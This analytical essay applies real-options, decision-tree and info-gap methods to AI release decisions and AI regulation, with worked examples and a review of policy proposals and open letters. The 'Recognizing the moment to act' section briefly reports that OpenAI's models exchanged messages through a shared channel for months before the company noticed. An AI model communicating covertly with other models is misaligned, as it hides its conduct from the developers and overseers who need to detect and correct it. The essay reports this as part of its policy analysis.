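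*Real Options Analysis and the Assumptions of Corporate Finance* defends the method by arguing that managers who accept ordinary discounted cash-flow valuation have already made the assumptions they need to value an option on an untraded asset. This argument works well for a factory, which managers routinely value by comparing it with traded businesses. It offers little help with a catastrophe, because managers have no comparable business and no cash flow to discount.

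### Decision trees

When no traded asset matches the project, analysts can use a decision tree. They draw a branch for each choice and each chance event, give each event a probability, and put a value on each final outcome. They then work backwards from the outcomes and pick the best choice at each decision point. *Value-at-Risk Analysis for Real Options in Complex Engineered Systems* (Hassan, de Neufville and colleagues, 2005) valued flexibility in satellites in a similarly simple way, by subtracting the expected value of a rigid design from that of a flexible one under assumed probabilities of demand.

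Smith and Nau showed in *Valuing Risky Projects* that the two approaches give consistent results when analysts apply both correctly. Analysts can also combine the two, using market prices for the risks that investors trade and their own probability estimates for the rest. An AI developer, for example, might use market prices for electricity but would still have to estimate the probability that a model is dangerous. Pindyck adds that when no traded asset tracks the risk, no general theory gives the correct discount rate either.

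Decision trees therefore require a forecast, which market pricing seemed to make unnecessary. But a developer can also use them to calculate how accurate that forecast needs to be.

### A release decision

Suppose a developer has a new model that is either safe or dangerous. With a wide release now, the developer gains 100 if the model is safe and loses 300 if it is dangerous. The developer can instead start with a limited release. A safe model then yields only 85, because the full release comes later. If the model is dangerous and the limited release reveals this, the developer withdraws it and loses 15. If the limited release doesn't reveal the danger, the developer goes on to the full release and loses 300.

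Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, and m the probability that the trial misses a danger that exists. The expected values are:

release now = 100(1 − p) − 300p = 100 − 400p

limited release first = 85(1 − p) − 15p(1 − m) − 300pm = 85 − p(100 + 285m).

The break-even probability is the value of p at which the two choices are equally good. Setting the expressions equal gives

p = 15/(300 − 285m).

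Above this figure, the limited release is better than an immediate one. The table also shows the value of a limited release when the chance of danger is 10%. An immediate release is worth 60 at that probability.

| Chance that the trial misses a danger (m) | Break-even probability of danger | Value of a limited release if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 75.0 |
| 0.5 | about 9.5% | 60.8 |
| 0.9 | about 34% | 49.4 |
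| 1 | 100% | 46.5 |

The same condition is easier to interpret in another form. A limited release is the better of the two when

285p(1 − m) > 15(1 − p).

The left side is the expected loss the developer avoids by catching a danger, and the right side is the expected value it loses by delaying a safe model. With p at 10% and a perfect trial, learning is worth 28.5 and the delay loses 13.5, so the option to stage the release is worth 15. In Traeger's terms, 28.5 is the quasi-option value and 15 is Dixit and Pindyck's option value.

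When the trial can't detect the danger, the left side is zero and the developer only loses by delaying. Outside the example, waiting without learning might still help a little, perhaps by giving hospitals time to prepare. But to justify a long trial, a developer has to say what it could learn and what it would do in response. A trial with a few hundred vetted customers might expose a model that often gives bad medical advice, but it would probably reveal nothing about the rare person who wants to make a pathogen, because that person is unlikely to be among the customers.

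The case for waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information about the land would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning. In the release example, the developer learns from the limited release and might learn much less by leaving the model unused for the same period. The argument for waiting then supports a small, closely watched release more than it supports no release.

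Developers can also choose how large a first release should be. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some results for a simple choice between full development and none need changing when intermediate levels are possible. A larger trial would probably catch more dangers, which would lower m, but it would also do more harm before the developer withdrew the model, which would raise the loss above 15.

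### Comparing a forecast with the break-even figure

The developer may not need a precise estimate of p. Suppose that the trial catches every danger and that withholding the model is worth 0. Immediate release is then best if p is below 5%, a limited release is best between 5% and 85%, and withholding the model is best above 85%. Two advisers who put the chance of danger at 8% and 60% should therefore both recommend the limited release.

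This agreement becomes less likely as the trial gets worse. If the trial misses half of all dangers, a limited release is best only when p is between about 9.5% and 35%. If it misses 90%, a limited release is never best. It beats immediate release only when p is above 34%, where both have negative expected values and withholding the model is better. A break-even figure for two choices can therefore mislead when a third is available. Unless the trial catches at least about 16% of dangers, it isn't worth running at any value of p.

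Gibson and Tang, of Harvard Kennedy School, consider break-even analysis as one tool for AI regulation whose costs and benefits are too uncertain for a standard cost-benefit analysis. It lets the advisers judge whether the probability p is above or below the break-even figure instead of estimating it exactly. But if credible estimates run from 2% to 20% and the break-even figure is 9.5%, they still have to argue about the probability.

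They also have to agree on the other numbers. The chance that the trial misses a danger is itself a forecast, and developers can't easily check it for a danger they have never seen. The size of the loss matters just as much, and estimates of catastrophic losses can easily differ by a factor of ten. If a dangerous release causes a loss of 3,000 instead of 300 and the trial misses half of all dangers, the break-even probability of danger falls from 9.5% to about 1%. The developer should then withhold the model if that probability is above about 5%, compared with 35% before.

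### Why greater uncertainty can raise option value

Volatility is how widely a value tends to move over a given period. Greater volatility usually makes an option more valuable, because its owner benefits from good outcomes and can avoid many of the bad ones. In the widget example, suppose next year's price will be $125 or $75 instead of $150 or $50. The average is still $100, so building now is still worth an expected $300. The factory will be profitable at either price, so waiting is worth only $273 and the company should build now. If the price will be $175 or $25, building now is still worth $300, but waiting is worth $511.

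Pindyck also presents a model, first studied by McDonald and Siegel, in which the value of a project changes continuously and at random. The company should wait until the project's value reaches V*, which is a multiple of its cost I:

V* = βI/(β − 1), where

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}.

Here r is the risk-free interest rate, σ is the yearly volatility, and δ is the yearly return that the company gives up by not owning the finished project. If r and δ are both 4%, a company facing volatility of 10% should invest once the project is worth about 1.4 times its cost. At 20% volatility, it should wait until the project is worth twice its cost, and at 30%, almost 2.8 times. A higher δ makes delay more expensive, so the company should invest at a lower multiple. With volatility at 20%, raising δ from 4% to 8% lowers the multiple from 2 to about 1.4. A higher δ can also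 represent competitors entering the market.

These precise results depend on a volatility figure that may not exist. A commodity trader can estimate volatility from years of prices, but Wang finds that analysts of many other projects have no efficient market to consult and no volatility figure they can justify. He warns against false precision in the option values they report. Alexander and Chen (2018), in *Model Risk in Real Option Valuation*, tested how option values depend on assumptions such as the investor's risk tolerance and the project's size relative to the investor's wealth. In some of their models, greater volatility lowered the option's value, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

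Deep uncertainty differs from high volatility. In Pindyck's model, the company knows how volatile the project's value is and can always see its current value. A developer with an unfamiliar AI model may know neither the range of possible harm nor whether harm has begun. If a danger is poorly understood, the potential loss may be larger, which makes a limited release more valuable as a trial, but the trial is also more likely to miss the danger. When the second effect is stronger, greater uncertainty makes a limited release less valuable.

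## The policy case for keeping options open

Option theory favours delaying an irreversible step if the delay brings useful information. In AI policy, the step could be a legislature passing a law or a developer releasing a model. But developers keep releasing models while a legislature waits, so people who accept the theory can recommend opposite policies.

### Waiting to regulate and waiting to release

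Rinehart (2025) treats unused regulatory authority as an option that a regulator can use now or hold until it knows more. In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, he argues that a new law should therefore have to justify the flexibility it uses up as well as its direct costs. He doesn't think waiting leaves people unprotected, because the US government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, along with powers to protect consumers and recall products. The International Center for Law & Economics makes a similar case for what it calls "strategic forbearance".

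Other economists treat AI that nobody has deployed yet as the option. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and find that it should adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. Gans (2024) shows how much this result depends on where the learning comes from. If regulators discover harms only through real use, faster adoption generally reveals them sooner, and the case for speed is stronger when society can reverse the adoption.

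Rinehart's argument works well for detailed laws about poorly understood products, which legislators may get wrong and then struggle to repeal. It is weaker for catastrophes, because a government that waits until an epidemic has started still has its authority but can no longer use it for most of its intended purpose. Rinehart replies that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. But outsiders can rarely detect a danger inside a company unless the company is required to disclose information, which usually takes a new law. He also acknowledges that flexibility for regulators creates uncertainty for companies, which often ask for legislation to remove it.

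Governments can also keep their options open after they pass a law. In *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Gibson and Tang (2025) treat regulation as an investment that comes with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. They want policymakers to err on the side of caution, monitor the results and reopen decisions as evidence arrives.

The option to repeal a rule can lower the chance of danger needed to justify adopting it. Suppose a rule costs 10 a year for ten years and prevents a loss of 1,000 if the danger is real. A government that must keep the rule for all ten years should adopt it only if the chance of danger is above 10%. If a review after two years will reliably show whether the danger is real, and the government will repeal the rule if it isn't, the threshold falls to about 2%.

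The lower figure holds only if the government repeals unnecessary rules. The International Center for Law & Economics would require the government to reconsider its rules through periodic reviews and sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. A sunset clause makes a law easier to undo, which weakens the case for waiting to pass it, but it could also end a useful protection if legislators are deadlocked.

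### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, share Rinehart's worry about premature rules, but they think an unprepared government has few real options to preserve. In *Radical Optionality*, they argue that governments should avoid overregulation for now while building the ability to regulate competently later.

The case for keeping options open rests on four assumptions. The first is that there is a real possibility AI will bring a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years. The second is that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to handle them. The third is that a technology this important to national security will inevitably need some government oversight. The fourth is that governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they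 can't wait until the systems exist.

Winter and Bullock reject leaving AI to the market because they think this tacitly assumes AI will stay fairly weak. They accept that governments overregulated nuclear power but point out that almost nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons. If AI becomes similarly dangerous, an unprepared government may regulate harshly and badly. Even the private regulators that some writers propose would need a competent public office to license them.

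Winter and Bullock also reject the strict precautionary principle, which would forbid a technology until its developer proves it safe, because they think it ignores the harm that regulation can do. Some scholars reply that even a small chance of an infinite loss, such as human extinction, outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that authoritarian states would continue the research anyway, and that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They object less to the European Union's version, which weighs the drawbacks of regulating against those of not regulating.

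Winter and Bullock argue that anticipatory governance, in which regulators predict a technology's course and write rules early, fails because governments have predicted so badly. In 1992, Congress passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Winter and Bullock admit that their own strategy also depends on predictions, but only that transformative AI may arrive and that it would probably have military uses, and a government can act on these without predicting when it will arrive.

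Winter and Bullock would first build the capacity to gather information. Companies would publish some facts about their models and report more sensitive ones to a government agency, and independent auditors would check whether companies follow their own safety plans. Employees could report serious dangers without fear of retaliation, even if their employer had broken no law. Winter and Bullock cite Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. A company could probably have legally released such a model without warning, which undermines Rinehart's claim that existing powers are enough.

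Governments would also test models themselves, share findings with allies and hire more experts, perhaps including a reserve corps for emergencies. They would set security standards for model weights, because postponing a release is no use if a foreign state has already stolen the model.

The remaining proposals keep the law flexible. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions. They also oppose blocking state AI laws before Congress has a replacement.

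### The argument from a 5% chance

Winter and Bullock say governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on these capacities. They argue that even a 5% chance of some good effect on the most important invention in history would justify a measure "a thousand times over".

This is an expected-value argument, even though the strategy is meant to avoid relying on uncertain predictions. Suppose a programme costs $100 million and has a 5% chance of working. It breaks even if success is worth $2 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, success would need to lower its probability by only 0.002 percentage points. To repay the programme's cost a thousand times over, success would have to lower that probability by two percentage points, which is a lot to expect from one programme.

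The argument therefore supports cheap measures without a precise forecast, but it can't help a government choose among them, because it justifies almost all of them. Governments have to choose, since expert staff and political capital are scarce even when money isn't.

The 95% figure also rests on the assumption that a failed measure only loses money. If a measure has a 5% chance of helping and a 5% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit is zero even before subtracting its cost. Winter and Bullock use similar reasoning against the precautionary principle. They tell governments to be wary of counterproductive measures, and argue that the measures they propose would cost taxpayers money but place only a negligible burden on companies.

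Estimates of that burden vary. The Bureau of Industry and Security, a US trade agency, once proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock describe this as about five companies each sending one email every few months. The blog From the New World cites Rinehart's estimate that complying with the bureau's reporting rule would take each business up to 1,140 hours. That is more than half a year's work for one employee, so the email comparison is misleading. The cost is still small for a company that spends billions on computing, but it could be serious for a start-up if legislators widened the rule.

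### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

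The letter warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It says that society "may need the option to buy time", and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to do so, but it doesn't call for a slowdown now. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that 1,224 people had signed by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and that both companies endorsed it. By one count, the signatories made up about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

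The letter was easier to sign because it asked only for an option. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, because he thought it negligent to have no plan for one. But the letter did not define the pacing mechanisms, as the Center for American Progress noted, so the signatories may have had quite different slowdowns in mind.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought the letter was too mild. He wrote that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilization at 2–20% and others put it above 90%, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this way about the chance of it collapsing. In terms of option theory, he thinks the danger of continuing already outweighs anything people might learn by waiting to slow down.

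### Low-regret measures

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, examined the letter's claims in August 2026. It found evidence that AI research is becoming more automated, but much less evidence about how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the institute's report, that they are not certain the benefits of pacing would outweigh its disadvantages.

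They therefore looked for measures that a government would be unlikely to regret. Each should target only serious and irreversible harms, without slowing the spread of existing AI, putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. Each should also be cheap, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger proves unlikely. Policymakers can check that last condition without agreeing on how likely the danger is, which makes it more useful for choosing among measures than the 5% argument.

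Four of the recommendations show how a measure can create a later choice:

- **Expert staff.** The institute would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and place some of its staff inside AI companies. The government could then decide whether to intervene using its own evidence as well as the companies' accounts.
- **Guidelines written in advance.** CAISI would define unacceptable risks from automated research and plan how companies could move staff and computing power to safety work or useful applications. A government could then choose to slow the riskiest research without improvising a response. The institute doesn't think that current conditions justify using such a plan.
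- **Verification technology.** Researchers would develop ways to check how a data centre is being used, for example by measuring its power consumption or re-running a small sample of its work. Rival countries could then agree to limit only the most dangerous research. To check an agreement today, they would probably need intrusive inspections or data-centre closures. By optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on this technology.
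- **A secure computing facility.** If a company developed an especially dangerous model, it could move the weights to a government facility built to resist theft by foreign states. RAND puts the cost at $37–50 million for a trial version and $277–345 million for a larger one.

These measures fit the institute's criteria fairly well, since better testing and security would be useful in many futures. The label "low-regret" is harder to defend for some of the other 19. For example, the institute proposes tightening controls on chip exports to China while using talks with China to develop shared guidelines and prepare for verification. It argues that a larger American lead would provide more time and bargaining power. But tighter controls could also make China less willing to cooperate, so a measure that preserves one option might weaken another.

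### Recognizing the moment to act

This preparation helps only if someone recognizes when to use it. Winter and Bullock's main answer is that better information will help governments notice a danger and respond to it less clumsily. The Hugging Face breach partly supports them, since neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose it, according to the Institute for Progress. But a company can report only what it knows. OpenAI's models had been exchanging messages through a shared channel for months, and the company discovered this only after the breach, Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Outside audits and tests would therefore have to look for problems that companies have missed.

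Even with better information, people may not agree. In August, people who knew about the breach drew very different conclusions from it. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thought it irrational for anyone at a frontier company to keep making models more capable. Senator Bernie Sanders told three companies to pause, citing their earlier promises. Mowshowitz didn't think the time to pause had come, but was much less sure than two weeks before. Ball wanted any future slowdown to be temporary and to leave progress much faster than it was then.

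In a short restatement of the essay, Bullock (2026) concedes that he can't promise everyone will agree on when regulation is necessary. One reader replied that deciding when to use the option was the harder problem. Winter and Bullock would leave the decision to governments overseen by elected politicians. They also suggest if-then rules, which settle the timing in advance but require a threshold that is hard to choose.

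A government that recognizes when to act also needs the legal power to do so. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its opponents. They believe such abuse had already begun in a contract dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic. They expect testing, reporting and hiring to be much harder to abuse, and they would require governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

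Their caution is reasonable, but it doesn't ensure that a government will have the legal power to act. A financial option obliges the other side to trade if its owner chooses, whereas a government with excellent information but no emergency powers may first have to persuade its legislature to pass a law. Winter and Bullock would reduce this delay by letting agencies write and update rules, although they note that the Supreme Court has limited how much power Congress can delegate. Congress itself may be slow, since by their count it passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

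## Info-gap analysis: how it ranks choices by the error they can survive

A developer that keeps its options open must still decide what to do in the meantime, and its estimate of the danger may be badly wrong. Info-gap analysts compare choices by how wrong that estimate could be before each choice might fail a stated requirement, rather than trying to improve the estimate.

*Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2001) sets out info-gap analysis for people who have a best estimate but don't know how far off it might be. Yakov Ben-Haim is a mechanical engineer, and one of his simplest examples is a beam.

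### From an estimate to a robustness figure

Suppose an engineer has to approve a beam that is 4 metres long and supported at both ends. She estimates that it will carry 1,000 newtons per metre, spread evenly. The load bends the beam most at its middle, where the bending moment equals the load per metre times the square of the length, divided by 8. That gives 2,000 newton-metres, which is below the 3,000 above which the beam fails.

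The true load may differ from her estimate anywhere along the beam, so she defines a series of sets of possible loads, each labelled by a number h. The set for h = 0 contains only her estimate. The set for h = 100 contains every load within 100 newtons per metre of the estimate, and the set for h = 200 contains all of those and more. She doesn't claim to know how large h really is, or that any load in a set is more likely than another.

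For each set, she finds the load that bends the beam most, which exceeds her estimate by h along the whole length. The beam fails once the load passes 1,500 newtons per metre, so its robustness is 500. A 3-metre beam of the same strength would have a robustness of about 1,667.

Info-gap robustness is the largest error in a best estimate that a choice can survive while still meeting a stated requirement. When a larger result is better, the formula is

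robustness(q, r) = max { h : R(q, u) ≥ r for every u in U(h) }.

Here q is the choice, u is the uncertain quantity, and U(h) is the set of values u can take if the best estimate is off by at most h. R(q, u) is the result, and r is the lowest acceptable result. For the beam, smaller bending moments are better, so the engineer sets a maximum instead of a minimum.

A stricter requirement can only lower robustness or leave it unchanged. If the engineer demanded a bending moment of no more than 2,000 newton-metres, exactly what she expects, a single extra newton per metre of load would break the requirement. A requirement set at the estimated result therefore has zero robustness, which Ben-Haim calls "zeroing" in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* (2020). For this reason he objects to choosing the option with the best estimated result. He recommends satisficing, the economist Herbert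 Simon's term for aiming for a result that is good enough.

### A reversal of preference

This can change a choice, as in the release decision from the real-options analysis. An immediate release is worth 100 − 400p and starting with a limited release is worth 85 − p(100 + 285m), where p is the chance that the model is dangerous and m is the chance that the trial misses a danger. If the developer estimates p at 2% and is sure that the trial catches everything, so that m is 0, an immediate release is worth 92 and starting with a limited release is worth 83.

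Now let the estimate of p be wrong by a fraction h, so that an h of 1 means an error of 100%. In the worst case, p is 0.02(1 + h). If the developer requires an expected value of at least r, then

robustness of releasing now = (92 − r)/8

robustness of a limited release = (83 − r)/2.

| Required expected value | Error that releasing now survives | Error that a limited release survives |
|---|---|---|
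| 90 | 0.25 (p up to 2.5%) | None, even if the estimate is right |
| 85 | 0.875 (p up to 3.75%) | None, even if the estimate is right |
| 80 | 1.5 (p up to 5%) | 1.5 (p up to 5%) |
| 70 | 2.75 (p up to 7.5%) | 6.5 (p up to 15%) |
| 60 | 4 (p up to 10%) | 11.5 (p up to 25%) |
| 0 | 11.5 (p up to 25%) | 41.5 (p up to 85%) |

An immediate release is more robust if the developer requires more than 80 points, and a limited release is more robust below that. The immediate release leads by 9 points when h is 0, but it loses 8 points for each increase of 1 in h, while the limited release loses 2. The two are equal when p is 5%, which is also the break-even probability from the real-options calculation.

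In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim calls this preference reversal, because people with the same information should choose differently if they need different results. He considers it typical of an "innovation dilemma", in which the newer option looks better but is more uncertain. His 2025 lecture, *Info-Gap Theory*, still presented the method in these terms.

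The reversal gives a clear reason to accept a lower estimated value. A developer that requires a value of only 60 can give up 9 points on its best estimate to tolerate a 25% chance of danger instead of 10%. But the result depends on the requirement, which somebody has to choose. A company short of revenue could sincerely set it at 85 and conclude that immediate release was more robust. Ben-Haim doesn't treat the requirement as fixed in advance, and expects people to examine several before deciding. A developer that uses the method to justify a release to outsiders should therefore show them the whole table, because different rows can favor different choices.

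The requirement in this example also applies to an average. If p is 10%, an immediate release has an expected value of 60, but the developer will either gain 100 or lose 300. A choice can therefore be very robust in this sense and still end in disaster.

### Favourable surprises

Estimates can also be wrong in a helpful direction. Ben-Haim's companion measure, opportuneness, is the smallest error that would make a much better result possible:

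opportuneness(q, w) = min { h : R(q, u) ≥ w for at least one u in U(h) }.

The letter w stands for the hoped-for windfall. A low figure is good here because it means even a small favourable error could produce the windfall.

Suppose the developer hopes for 95. An immediate release would reach it if p were 1.25% instead of 2%, an error of 0.375. A limited release can't reach 95, because it is worth at most 85 even if the model is certainly safe.

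According to Ben-Haim, most people rank their choices by robustness and use opportuneness for fine-tuning. At a requirement of 80, for example, the two releases are equally robust, and opportuneness breaks the tie in favour of releasing now. This tie-break would be reasonable for an investor risking personal savings, but it is a poor one for a dangerous model because the developer would collect most of the windfall while other people would bear most of the harm.

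### The Sumatran rhino

Most decisions involve several uncertain numbers. In *Robust Decision-Making under Severe Uncertainty for Conservation Management*, Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2005) reanalysed a 1980s decision about how to save the Sumatran rhino. An earlier analysis had favoured captive breeding, but the breeding failed to increase the population, and capturing the animals harmed at least some wild populations.

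Regan and colleagues compared three plans: captive breeding, creating a new reserve, and moving the animals. They assigned probabilities to four threats, which were poaching, habitat loss, disease, and demographic accidents such as too few births in a small population. For each threat and each plan, they estimated the rhinos' chance of surviving for 30 years. All these figures were illustrative judgements. On the best estimates, captive breeding gave a 19.5% chance of survival, a new reserve 14%, and moving the animals 9.5%.

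They then let every threat probability and survival chance be wrong by up to the same fraction, with the four threat probabilities still summing to 1. Captive breeding is more sensitive to such errors because it does very well against poaching but has only a 1% chance of success against demographic accidents, which they considered the most likely threat. On their numbers, captive breeding and the new reserve are equally robust at an error of about 41%, where each guarantees a survival chance of only about 7%.

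Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, cites this case as one where info-gap analysis would have changed the decision. That is true only if the managers would have accepted a survival chance below about 7%. If they had required 12%, captive breeding would have met that target with errors of up to about 22%, and the new reserve with errors of up to only about 11%. The failure of captive breeding doesn't show which choice was right because, as Regan and colleagues point out, the original estimates could have been correct and the rhinos unlucky.

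### When the trial may be worse than expected

A developer is unlikely to be sure that its trial catches every danger, so its estimate of m needs to be positive. If the estimate is exactly 0, a fractional error leaves m at 0 however large h becomes, and the calculation treats the trial as perfect.

Suppose, then, that p and m can both be wrong by the same fraction, and that the developer requires an expected value of 60. Releasing now doesn't depend on the trial, so it still survives an error of 4. For a limited release, write x for 1 + h and m<sub>0</sub> for the estimated chance of missing a danger. In the worst case, its value is

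85 − 0.02x(100 + 285m<sub>0</sub>x) = 85 − 2x − 5.7m<sub>0</sub>x².

Setting this equal to 60 and solving for x gives the results below.

| Estimated chance that the trial misses a danger | Estimated value of a limited release | Error it survives | p and m at that error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82.7 | About 5.5 | 13% and 32% |
| 20% | 81.9 | About 2.9 | 8% and 78% |

A limited release is more robust than releasing now under the first estimate but less robust under the second, even though its estimated value differs by less than 1 point between the two rows. The ranking changes when the estimated miss rate passes about 10.5%, so two engineers who put it at 8% and 13% would recommend opposite choices. Nobody has run this trial on a real danger, so both figures would be guesses.

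The estimate of p now matters in the same way. When only p could be wrong, starting from 1% or 3% would not have changed which release was more robust, because that depended only on the highest p each could tolerate. When both p and m can be wrong, the starting estimates also determine how fast they grow relative to each other. If the estimated miss rate is 20% and the developer raises its estimate of p from 2% to 4%, a limited release becomes slightly more robust than releasing now, at 1.55 against 1.5.

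Other modelling choices can also reverse the ranking. With the earlier estimates of 2% and 20%, if errors are measured in percentage points instead of fractions, releasing now survives an error of 8 points in each number and a limited release survives about 11. If errors stay fractional but the loss of 300 can also be wrong, releasing now survives an error of about 1.4 and a limited release about 1.6. In both cases, the limited release is again the more robust choice, although the developer has learned nothing new about the model or the trial.

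Analysts can adapt the sets to what they know. Regan and colleagues note that the sets can allow for errors that tend to occur together, or for numbers that could be further off in one direction than the other. This helps an engineer who has measured similar beams under similar loads, but a developer guessing about an unfamiliar danger has little evidence for preferring one pattern of errors to another.

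### The objection that the analysis is local

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has argued since 2006 that this dependence on the starting point is a fundamental flaw. He launched a campaign to contain the theory's spread in Australia and calls it "voodoo decision theory". The mathematics behind his criticism is sound, though the insult has probably made the dispute harder to settle.

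Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, starts from Ben-Haim's own description of severe uncertainty, in which the best estimate is poor and may be far from the truth. Yet an info-gap analyst works outwards from that estimate and stops at the first error that could break the requirement. Sniedovich proves that possibilities beyond that point don't affect the robustness figure, however far they extend.

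Robustness figures can therefore overstate or understate how widely a choice works. A choice that fails just beside the estimate but works everywhere else would rank below one that works only near the estimate.

He illustrates the problem with an investor who divides money between two assets and requires a return of at least 10. If the investor's best estimates of the assets' values are 16 and 14, the most robust plan puts 60% of the money in the first. With estimates of 20 and 20, it puts half in each, and the robustness figure almost doubles. As the first estimate rises from 10 to 20 and the second falls from 20 to 10, the recommended share of the first asset rises from 0% to 100%. An investor who is severely uncertain about these values has no good reason to choose one pair of estimates over another.

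Sniedovich concludes that supporters of the theory face a dilemma. Robustness near the estimate provides little reassurance if the uncertainty is severe, but if the estimate is good enough to make the nearby region the important one, the uncertainty isn't severe. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, he compares the procedure to feeding a rumour into a model and expecting a reliable decision.

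Ben-Haim (2010) replies that the sets usually keep growing without limit, so the analysis isn't confined to one neighbourhood. He accepts that a different best guess will usually change the decision, but says the method doesn't assume the guess is correct, because its purpose is to find out how wrong the guess could be. He adds in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult* that a robustness figure justifies confidence only near the estimate if it is small, and over a wide range if it is large.

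This reply works well when a choice tolerates almost anything that could plausibly happen. If a limited release meets its requirement for every p up to 85%, few people will care whether the first estimate was 2% or 4%. The reply works less well for ranking two choices that both fail within the plausible range. An error of 4 raises an estimate of 2% only to 10%, and some experts would put the danger higher. Ben-Haim says that people must judge for themselves how much robustness is enough, but to do so they need some idea of how wrong their estimate is likely to be, which they said they didn't know.

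Some users have defended the method by arguing that the truth is more likely to be near the estimate than far from it. Hayes and colleagues object that this argument contradicts the theory's own premise, in a passage that Sniedovich reproduces in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013). Info-gap sets carry no information about likelihood. An analyst who has such information should state it so that others can question it.

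### Robustness and the chance of success

Ben-Haim's more ambitious reply is a set of proofs that, under certain conditions, any change that makes a choice more robust also makes it more likely to meet the requirement. He calls these results "proxy theorems" because robustness then serves as a substitute for a probability that nobody knows.

The release example shows when this works. If the trial catches every danger and the developer requires 60, releasing now meets the requirement when p is at most 10%, and a limited release meets it when p is at most 25%. Any p low enough for releasing now is also low enough for a limited release, so a limited release is at least as likely to meet the requirement, whatever odds anyone gives to the different values of p.

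That guarantee no longer holds when m is uncertain. If p is 9% and the trial misses 90% of dangers, releasing now meets the requirement and a limited release doesn't. If p is 12% and the trial misses 10%, the reverse is true. Which choice is more likely to succeed then depends on how likely these combinations are, which the robustness figures don't measure. The proxy argument is strongest in simple cases where the more robust choice is already easy to identify.

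### Wald's maximin rule

The other part of the dispute is whether the theory is new. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed the maximin rule, short for maximizing the minimum, which picks the choice whose worst possible result is best. Sniedovich illustrates it with sealed envelopes. One contains either $201 or $202, and another could contain anything from $2 to $500 million. A person following this rule opens the first.

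Sniedovich proves that info-gap robustness is a case of this rule. In the corresponding game, the developer chooses a release plan and names an error h, and an opponent then picks the most damaging values within that error. The developer scores h if the plan still meets the requirement and 0 otherwise. The highest score the developer can guarantee is the info-gap robustness of the best plan. With a perfect trial and a requirement of 60, the developer can guarantee a score of 4 by releasing now or 11.5 by starting with a limited release.

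In *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* (2010), Sniedovich adds that robustness is equivalent to the radius of stability, a term engineers and mathematicians were using by the early 1960s for the largest disturbance around a starting point that a system can withstand. *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011) independently supports the link to worst-case rules with a proof that, under mild conditions, info-gap analysis gives the same solutions as minimizing the worst expected loss separately for each size of error.

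Ben-Haim accepts that an observer can always describe an info-gap decision as a maximin decision by assuming a suitable size of error, and that the same computer methods often work for both. But he argues that people using the two rules can choose differently. Suppose the developer has a perfect trial and believes that p could be as high as 8%. At 8%, releasing now is worth 68 and a limited release 77, so a developer using ordinary maximin would choose the limited release. If the developer requires at least 85, only an immediate release can reach it, so a developer using info-gap analysis would release now.

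Both claims are correct because they concern different scores. Ben-Haim compares the two rules when the score for each worst case is the value of the release. In Sniedovich's proof, the score is the size of the error the developer survives.

Ben-Haim's example also shows a weakness in his info-gap rule, which treats every result below the required level as the same failure. The developer that requires 85 therefore chooses the option with the lower worst case. This may make sense for a company that will go bankrupt if it earns less than 85, but in a decision about catastrophic harm it is dangerous to count a result of 84 as no better than a loss of 300.

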